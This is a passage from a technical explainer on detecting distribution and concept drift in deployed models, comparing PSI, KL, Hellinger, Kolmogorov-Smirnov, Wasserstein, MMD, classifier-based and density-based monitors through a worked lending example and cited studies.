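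When the features cause the label, P(X) describes the causes and P(Y|X) describes how they produce the label, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, if income affects repayment, a rise in applicants' incomes isn't evidence that people on a given income have become more or less likely to repay. A change in how likely they are to repay wouldn't show up in applicants' incomes either.

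When the answer causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms, the process is P(X|Y) and the causes are P(Y). Both of the quantities that matter to the operator then depend on P(Y):

P(X) = Σ P(X|y) P(y), summed over the classes y

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X), and it normally changes P(X) too, unless two different sets of class frequencies would produce the same P(X). Schölkopf and colleagues call P(X|Y) *injective* when that can't happen. With a finite number of classes and feature values, P(X|Y) is injective if no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two classes, their feature distributions only have to differ.

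The lender's example meets this condition, because 43% of defaulters are self-employed and only 18% of repayers are. If label shift is the only change, the lender can estimate the default rate from the self-employed share. A share of 20.0% implies a default rate of 7%, and a share of 21.7% implies 14%. But the share moves by only about one percentage point for every four-point change in the default rate. In a month with 1,000 applications, chance alone typically moves the share by 1.3 points, and hence the estimated default rate by about five.

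The calculation also depends completely on the assumption. When the lender advertises to freelancers and their share rises to 40%, the calculation gives a default rate of 88%, but the true rate is 9%. The lender can't tell from the inputs which kind of change has occurred, because a monitor of this one feature measures only the share.

Some evidence suggests that the causal direction matters in practice. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that extra unlabelled inputs should improve a classifier when the answer causes the features, but not when the features cause the answer, and they found this pattern in results from three earlier studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language data. But this evidence concerns learning from a stable population, so it supports the reasoning behind the premise without testing whether drift in P(Y|X) comes with drift in P(X).

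The theory also covers only a cause and an effect with no hidden influence on both, which is seldom the situation in loan data. A recession can make people borrow more relative to their income and also make repayment less likely at every level of debt. Debt ratios and P(Y|X) then change together, even though neither change causes the other. A shared hidden cause is probably the best reason to expect input drift to accompany concept drift.

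Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, provide the most direct measurements of how covariate shift relates to concept drift. They used two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology and social science experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. For pairs of sites, they compared the difference in participants' recorded traits, such as age, education, income and political views, with the difference in outcomes that remained among people with the same traits. The remaining difference in outcomes was rarely negligible, and correcting for traits alone gave forecasts for a new site that were wrong too often. But on a standardised scale, this difference was often no larger than the difference in traits. Forecast ranges built on that relation were about as reliable as intended and much narrower than ranges built for the worst case.

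If the relation held for loans, an input monitor that raised no alarm would also give some reassurance that P(Y|X) had not changed much. Jin and colleagues explain the relation with a model in which many small, random influences disturb the data in no particular direction. They restrict this explanation to settings where people try to keep conditions the same, and they name a change of recruitment strategy as a case where it may fail. An advertising campaign aimed at freelancers is such a change. They also compared places, whereas a monitor compares time periods.

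### When concept drift leaves the inputs alone

The premise fails most clearly when the data omit the cause of the change. The cut in working hours is one case, because the form records the applicant's type of employment but not the hours. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs gives the example of a clothing shop that recommends items to a customer who moves from the tropics to Alaska. Heavy coats become relevant and light shirts don't, although the shop's range stays the same. The report presents this as concept drift with no change in P(X), but it also lists the customer's location among the features, and a monitor that tracked location could detect the move. The example works only if the shop doesn't record where its customers live, so whether drift is visible depends partly on which features are collected.

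Fraud is harder to detect because the people causing the drift have a reason to hide it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. Even a careless change is difficult to see in the overall inputs. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 card payments are fraudulent, and that the fraudsters switch from buying expensive electronics to buying groceries. The other 998 payments follow the same distribution as before, so the distribution of a single payment can move by a total variation distance of at most 0.002. A monitor that tracked purchases of expensive electronics might detect a dip, but the dip would look like a fall in fraud.

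### How often real shifts change P(Y|X)

In the 2023 conference paper *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured which kind of shift reduces accuracy on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like loan files). Using five datasets from the American census and from traffic records, they trained a model in one place, such as California, and tested it in another, such as Puerto Rico. To separate the two possible causes of the lost accuracy, they compared the places on the kinds of case that were common in both. A loss that persists there can't come from a different mix of inputs, so the method attributes it to P(Y|X).

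They found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. According to the paper's introduction, changes in P(Y|X) were the main source of the loss in 80% of these pairs, but according to a later section, they accounted for more than half of the loss in 87%. For income prediction, accuracy fell by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of the fall came from changes in P(Y|X). The researchers also created an artificial covariate shift by changing the mix of ages within California. The method attributed none of the resulting loss to changes in P(Y|X), which is some evidence that it separates the two sources of loss correctly.

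Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the changes in P(Y|X). For example, local economic conditions affect income but are not among the features. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and contrasts tables with images, which people tend to label consistently wherever the pictures come from. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common type of shift.

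These figures show that an input monitor is not a reliable measure of lost accuracy, but they don't refute the premise that concept drift is accompanied by input drift. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from changes in P(Y|X), and P(X) can change at the same time. Puerto Rico's population differs from California's in many recorded ways, so an input monitor would very likely have raised an alarm. The size of that alarm would have been a poor guide to the loss, because most of the loss came from the change in P(Y|X).

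Nearly all of their comparisons were also between places. In the one example they highlight over time, which predicts public health insurance coverage with data from 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of that drop came from changes in P(Y|X). One example can't establish that change over time usually affects P(Y|X) less, but it is a reason not to apply the 80% figure directly to a deployed model.

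Before most of the sustained drops in the quality of Sanderink's stock rankings, an operator watching the inputs would have seen nothing unusual. Sanderink dated 39 occasions on which ranking quality dropped and stayed low for at least three days. In 23 of them (59%), a combined measure of drift in the features, scores and correlations had not risen above its usual average during the previous 20 trading days, though it would presumably do so in many ordinary months. The measure did have some value as a warning, because it predicted poor rankings ten trading days ahead with an AUROC of 0.64.

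An early, incomplete form of the label worked better on those 23 occasions. The full label is a stock's return over 20 days, but its return over the first five is available 15 days sooner. In the part of the data used to develop the method, a monitor of these partial returns caught 10 of 21 such breaks, while a monitor that waited for the full label caught 5 at the same false-alarm rate. When both caught a break, the partial-return monitor typically caught it 25 trading days earlier. The bound on input monitors doesn't apply to the partial return because it is part of the outcome. The lender can use missed payments in a similar way. In April, it can compare the share of January's borrowers who have missed a payment with the share among earlier borrowers at the same point in their loans, nine months before the full labels arrive.

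## Signals based on the divergence between two samples

In the first weeks after the January loans go out, the lender has applications but no missed payments. It can check the applications for change by computing a *divergence* between the reference window and the current window. A divergence, such as the total variation distance, is a number that is zero if two distributions are identical and positive if they differ. The lender needs to know both how large the divergence is and whether chance could have produced it. A measure that credit analysts have used for decades shows that the answers to these two questions can be very different.

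### The population stability index

To compute the *population stability index* (PSI) of a feature, the operator divides its range into bins and finds the share of each window that falls into each bin. If pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of current cases, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

No term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The bins usually hold equal shares of the reference window. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) used ten such bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, which it describes as the standard industry setting. Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as no material change.

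Suppose the lender uses four income bands, each with a quarter of the applicants in the reference window. In the current window, the lowest band has shrunk and the highest has grown:

| Income band | Reference | Current | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |

The PSI is about 0.085, which is under the 0.1 mark. Now suppose the current window holds 1,000 applications, and the reference window is so large that its shares are practically exact. If nothing had changed, the lender would expect 250 applications in each band, but it has 150, 250, 250 and 350. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

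100²/250 + 0 + 0 + 100²/250 = 80

The statistic has three degrees of freedom because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. Chance alone produces a value above 7.8 about one time in twenty, and a value of 80 or more about three times in 10¹⁷. The change is certainly real, even though the PSI is below the usual threshold.

With only 40 current applications, the same shares would mean 6, 10, 10 and 14 applicants. The PSI would still be 0.085, but the chi-squared statistic would be 3.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 36% of the time. An operator who looks only at PSI would treat both cases alike, and in small batches chance alone can push PSI over the alarm threshold. Relying only on the p-value would trigger alarms for even trivial changes once the windows are large enough. It makes sense to raise an alarm only when the difference is unlikely to be due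 to chance and is also large enough to meet a threshold the operator set in advance for what is worth investigating.

Neither number measures the effect on the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two separate tests for medical models. The first tests whether the data have changed. The second, which needs labels, tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses.

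PSI also depends on the bins. If everyone in the highest income band doubles their income, PSI doesn't change, because they all stay in that band. A bin that is empty in only one sample makes PSI infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a small constant, and the result then depends on that constant. If a bin's share falls from 1% to nothing, its contribution to PSI is 0.046 with a constant of 0.0001 and 0.092 with a constant of 0.000001. With the smaller constant, this bin alone would bring the feature close to the 0.1 mark.

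### Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger

PSI is closely related to the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for binned data is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The KL divergence depends on which window comes first. In the income example, it is 0.041 for the current window relative to the reference and 0.044 the other way round. PSI is always the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which here is 0.085.

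The KL divergence of the current window from the reference is infinite if even one current case, such as an applicant with a new type of employment, falls into a bin that was empty in the reference window. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each window with an equal mixture of the two and averaging the two KL divergences. The mixture has cases wherever either window has them, so the result is always finite. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and in the income example it is 0.011. Such a small number is hard to interpret by itself, and an operator can't use the PSI thresholds for it.

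The *Hellinger distance* uses square roots in place of logarithms:

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed even when some bins are empty. In the income example it is 0.10. The square roots in its formula give a lot of weight to changes in rare categories. A rise from 0% to 1% adds about forty times as much to the sum as a rise from 10% to 11%. This helps if the lender wants to notice a new kind of applicant quickly, but it also makes the distance sensitive to a few stray cases.

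Ditzler and Polikar's Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method (HDDDM), from 2011, works on data that arrive in batches. For each batch, it computes the Hellinger distance from the reference for every feature and averages the results. It then checks how much this average has changed since the previous batch. If the change is unusually large compared with earlier ones, HDDDM raises an alarm and makes the current batch the new reference. Otherwise, it adds the batch to the reference. HDDDM can miss a slow drift because each batch changes the average only slightly and is then added to the reference.

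All of these measures become impractical when the operator bins many features jointly. Ten features with ten bins each give ten billion combinations, nearly all of them empty. According to Tan and colleagues, a 2019 survey of distance measures by Goldenberg and Webb recommended the Hellinger distance for data with one or a few features. It found that Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy handle many features better but take too long to compute on large samples.

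### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of reference cases at or below x, F_ref(x), with the corresponding share of current cases, F_cur(x). The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

In the income example, 75% of reference applicants are below the highest band, compared with 65% of current ones, so D is 0.10. D raises an alarm when it exceeds a *critical value*. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that when nothing has changed and the samples are large, √n·D has the same distribution for every continuous feature. One table of critical values therefore works for incomes, ages and loan amounts. With 1,000 current cases and a very large reference window, the critical value at the 5%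 level is about 0.043.

The KS statistic depends only on the share of cases that have moved past some value, so it can miss a drastic change in a few of them. If the application form starts recording 1% of incomes in cents, those incomes will be a hundred times too high, but the statistic can't exceed 0.01. The lender would need almost 20,000 current applications for a gap of that size to be significant. When rare values are critical, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution.

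The KS test is fast enough to run continuously. Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Computational Performance of Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, tested a streaming version, introduced by dos Reis and colleagues in 2016, that monitors a single feature. It increased the whole system's running time by 9% to 27%. After each alarm, the system requested true labels and trained a new model. On 581,012 records of forest cover, the test raised 400 alarms and the system requested labels for half of the data. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 61% for a model that was never retrained. On a smaller insect dataset, however, the test raised five alarms and the system's accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% without retraining. Werner and colleagues note that monitoring a different feature could have given different results.

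The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the cases in one sample would have to move to match the other sample. For one feature and windows of equal size, it can be calculated by sorting both samples, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the absolute differences between the pairs. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this form.

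Suppose the typical incomes in the lender's four bands are 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. Turning the reference into the current window means moving 10% of the applicants from 20,000 to 80,000, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 60,000 = 6,000. Unlike the earlier measures, the distance is in the feature's own units, so a loan officer can judge whether it is large. But the lender can't compare it with the distance for age or credit score without first putting the features on a common scale.

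The Wasserstein distance easily detects the incomes in cents. If the average income is 50,000, the error moves the distance by 49,500. But a single outlier has a similar effect. One applicant with a declared income of four million in a window of 1,000 adds about 4,000 to the distance, although the population has not changed. With several features, the values can't simply be sorted and paired, so a computer has to find the matching between the two samples with the smallest total distance. Tan and colleagues note that the time this takes grows with the cube of the sample size.

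### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares any number of features at once. It starts with a *kernel*, a function k that scores the similarity of two cases. The most common is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two cases, and the *bandwidth* σ determines how close they must be to count as similar. The score is 1 for identical cases, 0.61 for cases a distance σ apart, and 0.01 for cases 3σ apart. The squared MMD compares similarity within the windows to similarity between them:

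MMD² = (average k within the reference window) + (average k within the current window) − 2 × (average k between the windows)

If both windows come from the same population, a reference case is about as similar to a current case as to another reference case, and the estimated MMD is close to zero. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the usual unbiased estimate, which leaves out the similarity of each case to itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, including in how the features relate to each other.

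How large MMD² gets by chance depends on the data and the kernel, so no single table of critical values exists. Most operators use a permutation test, as in the earlier example with the self-employed share. They shuffle the pooled cases into two new windows, say 1,000 times, and compute MMD² for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD² is at least as large as the observed value.

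The bandwidth can determine whether the test detects anything. In the income example, MMD² is 0.020 with a bandwidth of 20,000. With a bandwidth of one million, all applicants count as nearly identical, and MMD² falls to 0.00004. A bandwidth of 1 would also fail, because real incomes seldom match to the last unit and hardly any two applicants would count as similar, even within the same window. Software often sets σ to the median distance between cases, which is a reasonable default if the change is about that large.

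The following table compares two changes in the applicants' incomes. In both, the lowest band shrinks from 25% to 15% of applicants. In the first, the ten percentage points go to the highest band, and in the second they go to the band just above the lowest.

| Measure | From 20,000 to 80,000 | From 20,000 to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Hellinger | 0.10 | 0.10 |
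| KS | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| MMD² (σ = 20,000) | 0.020 | 0.008 |

PSI, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger would give the same values if the lender listed the bands in random order. They therefore suit unordered categories such as type of employment, but they discard information about incomes. The KS statistic uses the order of the bands but not the distances between them. Only the Wasserstein distance and MMD reflect that the first change is larger.

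MMD is slow on large samples because it compares every case with every other. Two windows of 10,000 cases contain about 200 million pairs. A common shortcut, *random Fourier features*, turns each case into a list of a few hundred numbers and compares the average lists of the two windows, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this shortcut at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. It took 2.7 seconds to compare about 2.75 million rows with a reference of 100,000. The exact version took 36 seconds on samples of only 3,000 rows, partly because it included 200 permutations.

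### Changes in how features combine

Operators most often run PSI or the KS test on each feature in turn. This misses any change that affects only the relation between features. Suppose the lender records whether each applicant has a low or high income and wants a small or large loan:

| | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, small loan | 40% | 10% |
| Low income, large loan | 10% | 40% |
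| High income, small loan | 10% | 40% |
| High income, large loan | 40% | 10% |

In both windows, half of the applicants have a low income and half want a large loan. PSI, KS and every other measure in the table of income changes are therefore exactly zero for each feature, and collecting more applications wouldn't help detect the change. But the correlation between income and loan size has reversed, and the share of applicants who have low incomes and want large loans, the group that should worry the lender most, has quadrupled. PSI calculated over the four combinations of income and loan size would be 1.66.

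The lender could add the ratio of loan size to income as a feature and monitor that too. This works if someone thought of the right combination in advance, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and some changes involve three or more features at once. Hinder and colleagues remark that, without the help of a machine, people can hardly notice a change that lies only in correlations.

Pullu and colleagues ran experiments on twenty artificial data streams from five families in which P(X) stays fixed while P(Y|X) changes, and included the true label as one of the columns. MMD and tests on random combinations of columns detected the change in every stream. PSI and similar measures, applied to one feature at a time, detected nothing in four of the families and succeeded in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data was generated. A KS test on each column in turn, including the label, detected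 the change in three families but missed it in every stream of the other two. These results confirm that a test on the whole set of columns can detect a changed relation between columns that single-column tests would miss. Because the tests had access to the label, the results don't show whether concept drift can be detected from inputs alone.

### The classifier test and D3

Another way to compare many features at once is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier has nothing to do with the deployed model, and it doesn't need the true answers:

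1. Give every case in the reference window the label 0 and every case in the current window the label 1.
2. Mix the cases and set some aside, for example half.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the 0 or 1 from the features.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.

If the two windows are the same size and come from the same population, no classifier can correctly identify which window new cases came from more than half the time on average. With 1,000 held-out cases, guessing gives an accuracy above 52.6% only about one time in twenty, so a higher result is evidence of a change. Accuracy has to be measured on held-out cases because a flexible classifier can memorise its training cases and separate them perfectly even when the populations are identical.

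The accuracy also indicates the size of the change. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½(1 + TV), the ceiling given earlier, with TV now measured between the two distributions of a single case. For the shift in income bands, TV is 0.10 and the best accuracy is 55%. For the reversed correlation, TV is 0.6, and a classifier that answers "new" whenever income and loan size don't match would be right 80% of the time.

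Whether a classifier finds that rule depends on its type. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it would learn nothing in the reversed-correlation example, where each feature has the same average in both windows. A decision tree could represent the rule, but the first split gives no improvement on its own, so a tree that grows one split at a time may not find it. The choice of classifier therefore matters as much as the choice of kernel in MMD.

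*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the cases most similar to it, and a 50/50 split. To get a p-value, it shuffles the 0s and 1s and repeats the test 60 to 80 times. With so few repetitions, the p-value can't fall much below 0.015. That is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, but not for the stricter levels an operator needs when running many tests.

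The test also produces a useful model of the change. If the classifier relies mainly on type of employment, the lender can start by investigating that feature. But the operator must first remove any feature that changes simply because time passes, such as the application date or a running application number. Otherwise, the classifier will use it to separate the windows perfectly every month.

The *Discriminative Drift Detector* (D3), which Gözüaçık and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the classifier test to a stream. It keeps two adjacent windows, one of older cases and one of recent cases, and moves both forward as new cases arrive. D3 trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two windows apart. If the classifier's performance exceeds a fixed threshold, D3 raises an alarm and resets its windows to adapt to the new data. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift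 detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the D3 paper describes a single split into training and test cases, but the published code uses cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn, so every case contributes to the measured performance.

The user sets D3's threshold directly, so it doesn't correspond to a known rate of false alarms. With its usual linear classifier, D3 can miss a reversed correlation, although users can choose a different classifier. D3 can also miss slow change because its reference window moves along with the data.

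Lukats and colleagues tested seven detectors on eleven real data streams and recommended D3 as one of three, depending on the performance metric. The other two were the Image-Based Drift Detector, which compares mean squared deviations between windows, and Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood, which uses a density estimate. This is only modest support for D3, because the position of every change was known in just one stream. For the rest, the researchers paired each detector with classifiers, restarted the classifiers after every alarm, and measured their accuracy. They note that this favours detectors that raise many alarms, since frequent retraining often improves accuracy whether or not anything has changed. They also used a metric that divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms.

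The classifiers in this benchmark received the true label after every prediction. Werner and colleagues left D3 out of their own tests because the available software continually retrains the main model on true labels. D3's accuracy under these conditions is therefore a poor guide to its value for a lender that waits a year for labels.

### Comparing the detectors under the same conditions

For their survey, Hinder and colleagues ran a standardized comparison of detectors on three kinds of artificial data, each with two relevant features. In the first, points were spread evenly over a square that moved diagonally. In the second, the correlation between two bell-shaped features changed sign. In the third, points in two overlapping squares rotated by 90 degrees. They added three noise features and generated streams of 750 cases with one sudden change at a random time. The detectors received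 overlapping chunks of 150 or 250 cases. The researchers repeated each set-up 500 times and used the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each detector's score separated chunks with a change from chunks without one.

When only the relation between features changed, the KS test performed close to chance. D3 with a random forest had similar difficulties, but the kernel methods did not. No classifier worked best for D3 on every dataset. Nearest neighbours gave the best results on the reversed correlation and the worst on the moving square. Hinder and colleagues conclude that operators should use what they know about the data to choose the features and model, and they cite earlier work in which this choice mattered more than the distance measure.

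The position of the boundary between the two windows also had a large effect. If the change happens in the middle of the current window, that window contains a mixture of old and new cases and differs less from the reference. ShapeDD, one of the best performers, addresses this by sliding two adjacent windows along the stream and computing the MMD at each step. As the windows pass over a sudden change, the MMD rises and falls in a predictable pattern, and ShapeDD runs the permutation test only where it finds that pattern. Two other methods that did well examine a whole stretch of data without fixing a boundary in advance. One tests whether the features depend on time, and the other looks for the best way to cut the stretch into segments. All the detectors did worse when the stream contained several changes.

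Hinder and colleagues developed ShapeDD and one of the other two methods, and every change in the comparison was sudden, the case ShapeDD was designed for. They acknowledge that their datasets are simple. The KS test's failure to detect changed correlations doesn't depend on these details, since it follows from what the test measures.

Adding noise features made every detector worse, but for different reasons. The KS test checks each feature separately, so the more features there are, the more likely one is to look changed by chance. MMD uses the distance between whole cases, and each irrelevant feature adds random distance between every pair until the real difference has little effect on the result. Dolin and colleagues likewise warn that tests on high-dimensional data can need many more cases and that MMD requires a suitable kernel.

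Tan and colleagues compared four measures on artificial data with 100 features. To save time, they divided the data into batches of 100 cases and computed the distance from training batches to reference batches and from the same training batches to current batches. A t-test then showed whether the second set of distances differed from the first. They used this method for the Wasserstein distance, MMD and KL, which they estimated from the distances between neighbouring cases, while the KS test examined each feature separately with a correction for the number of tests. In one of their experiments, each window had 5,000 cases, and the shares of changes that the measures missed in 100 simulations were as follows:

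| Change in all 100 features | KS | MMD | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rises by 0.04 standard deviations | 0% | 17% | 93% | 97% |
| Variance rises by 5% | 88% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Correlations rise from 0 to 0.08 | 95% | 23% | 0% | 94% |

False-alarm rates were between 4% and 7%. A test that raised alarms at random would also have a miss rate near 95%, so every measure failed completely or almost completely on at least one kind of change. The KS test did so well on the averages because all 100 features shifted, which gave it 100 chances to find a significant difference.

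Operators don't know in advance which row of the table the next change will belong to, so Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the p-values from all four measures. The network was 71% accurate overall, compared with 57.5% for KL, the best single measure. But it raised more false alarms (9% against 4%), and they tested it on the same kinds of change they had trained it on. A lender would need a record of confirmed past changes to train such a network.

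Singh compared detectors on American census data with 14 features, changing only age. Singh gradually shifted the recorded ages over ten days, by up to 20 years, and gave each detector 200 cases a day. At the largest shift, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days, PSI on 84%, the classifier test on 46%, and MMD on none. With a five-year shift, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days, PSI on 40%, and the other two on none. The classifier test used logistic regression and raised an alarm only at an AUROC of at least 0.6, which is a demanding threshold for a small shift.

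MMD's complete failure probably has more to do with the set-up than with the method. Singh used the default kernel and mentions no rescaling of the features. The census data include a statistical weight for each person that often exceeds 100,000. These weights can differ so much that a change of 20 years in age barely affects the distance between two people. MMD therefore needs tabular features to be put on a common scale first. Even then, a test that examines each feature separately is better suited to detecting a change in one feature out of 14.

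For images, the better test also depends on the type of change. Pullu and colleagues repeated an established benchmark with handwritten digits and small photographs, which have 784 and 3,072 pixel values each. When they added noise to every image, the KS test on single pixels typically detected it with samples of 50 images, while MMD needed 1,000. When only a tenth of the images were noisy, the KS test needed 10,000 images, and MMD did not detect the noise with samples of up to 1,000, the most they tested it on. But MMD did better when they removed some classes of image altogether. With 1,000 images, it detected the change in 60% of the tests on digits and 27% of those on photographs, compared with at most 27% and 13% for the KS tests.

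Their largest experiment, on 137.5 million rows of Trendyol's data, provides limited evidence about detecting changes in inputs because they changed only an artificial outcome column, not the features. This column was available to the tests. MMD with random Fourier features detected 80% of the stronger changes, with false alarms in 3.2% of the comparisons without a change. It was unreliable when less than 0.6% of the outcomes had changed.

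In the same experiment, the KS test on single columns raised an alarm in every comparison, even when Pullu and colleagues had changed nothing. They traced this to columns that behave like identification numbers. The reference consisted of the first rows of a table, and identifiers elsewhere in the data had a very different range, so the KS statistic was near its maximum from the start. The test correctly detected this difference. Sampling the reference rows at random from the whole normal period and leaving out identifiers would have avoided most of these alarms.

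## Signals based on density

A density-based monitor fits a model to the inputs in the reference window. The model assigns every possible input x a *density*, p(x), which is the probability per unit volume of feature space around x. The monitor then checks whether recent inputs have about the same densities under the model as the reference inputs did.

Computing a divergence requires samples from both windows, but a density monitor can often discard the reference sample once it has fitted the model. Outlier detection can use the same model, but it evaluates each input separately. Suppose the lender marks the least probable 1% of reference applications as unusual. In a month with 1,000 applications, it should expect about ten unusual ones, and each may be worth reviewing. Forty in one month would suggest drift, even if all of them are genuine.

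### Histograms that fit the data

The simplest density model is a histogram. A regular grid over many features has far too many cells, as the ten billion combinations in the earlier example showed. The *kdq-tree* avoids most of them by halving cells along one feature after another and stopping where few reference cases remain. *QuantTree* chooses its cuts so that every region holds a preset share of the reference cases. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) ran it with 16 equal regions and a window of 256 cases:

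1. Pick a feature at random and cut off the sixteenth of the reference cases with the lowest (or highest) values. This is one region.
2. Repeat on the remaining cases until there are 16 regions, each with a sixteenth of the reference cases.
3. Count how many of the latest 256 cases fall into each region. Without drift, the expected count is 16.
4. Compute the chi-squared statistic from these counts.

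Suppose one region now holds 40 applications, nine hold 14 and six hold 15. The statistic is 36 + 2.25 + 0.375, or about 38.6. Chance alone produces a value this large less than once in a thousand windows. The same threshold works for any kind of data, because the regions hold equal shares of the reference data whatever the features look like.

But 16 regions need only 15 cuts, so they involve at most 15 features. If the lender records 100 features, a change in one that isn't used for a cut goes unnoticed unless it also moves cases across an existing cut. More regions would help, but each would hold fewer cases. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020) describes finer partitions that detected drift more accurately in small samples but took longer to compute.

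### Mixtures and the log-likelihood

A *kernel density estimate* avoids the jumps that a histogram has at the edge of each cell. It places a small bell curve on every reference case and averages the curves, which gives a smooth density. A *Gaussian mixture* uses a few larger bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. With either model, the monitor can reduce each application to a single number, its *log-likelihood* log p(x). It can then compare these numbers between an old and a recent window with any test for one feature, such as a t-test or the KS test.

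Kuncheva's Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood detector (SPLL), from 2013, simplifies the mixture by using only the best-fitting bell for each case. Its main computation has four steps:

1. Group the reference cases into a few clusters. Compute the mean μ of each cluster and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together.
2. For each current case, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance* (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) to every cluster and keep the smallest. This is a squared distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations.
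3. Average these values over the current window.
4. Compare the average with d, the number of features. If nothing has changed and the clusters are bell-shaped and well separated, the average should be close to d.

Suppose the lender has one cluster and two uncorrelated features. Income averages 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the amount requested averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000. An applicant who earns 90,000 and wants 4,000 is 2 standard deviations above average on income and 1.5 below on amount, so the squared distance is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. Without drift, the average squared distance over 1,000 applications should be about 2, and chance typically moves it by only 0.06, so an average of 2.3 would be strong evidence of drift.

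### Changes that leave the likelihood alone

An average of exactly 2 would not prove that nothing had changed. Suppose the lender puts all d features on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model treats them as independent bell curves. Then

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, the sum of its squared features. The average log-likelihood therefore depends on the new inputs only through their mean squared length. In the reference period this is d, so any new distribution with a mean squared length of d passes. The table gives some examples for ten features:

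| Change | Mean squared length | Change in mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Every feature rises by half a standard deviation | 12.5 | −1.25 |
| Variance rises to 1.5 in five features and falls to 0.5 in the others | 10 | 0 |
| Every below-average value becomes equally far above average | 10 | 0 |
| The standard deviation of every feature halves | 2.5 | +3.75 |

A test on the spread of the log-likelihoods could detect the change in variances. It can't detect below-average values flipping to above average, because each case stays the same distance from the mean. But half of each feature's values have moved, so a KS test on any single feature would show a gap of 0.5.

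In the last row, by contrast, the new applicants cluster around the average, so each looks more typical than earlier applicants did. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the likelihood falls would miss this large change, so the alarm must also respond when the likelihood rises.

### Why more features make a change harder to detect

*Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* (Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) found a weakness that remains even when the density model is perfect. The paper measured the size of a change as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, the same quantity that PSI computes from bins, and held that size fixed while increasing the number of features.

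Alippi and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, moving or rotating the distribution shifts the mean log-likelihood by at most the size of the change. The log-likelihood's variance is d/2, where d is the number of features, because each feature adds random variation. The squared shift divided by the variance is therefore at most C/d, where C depends only on the size of the change. They call the decrease in this bound as d grows *detectability loss*.

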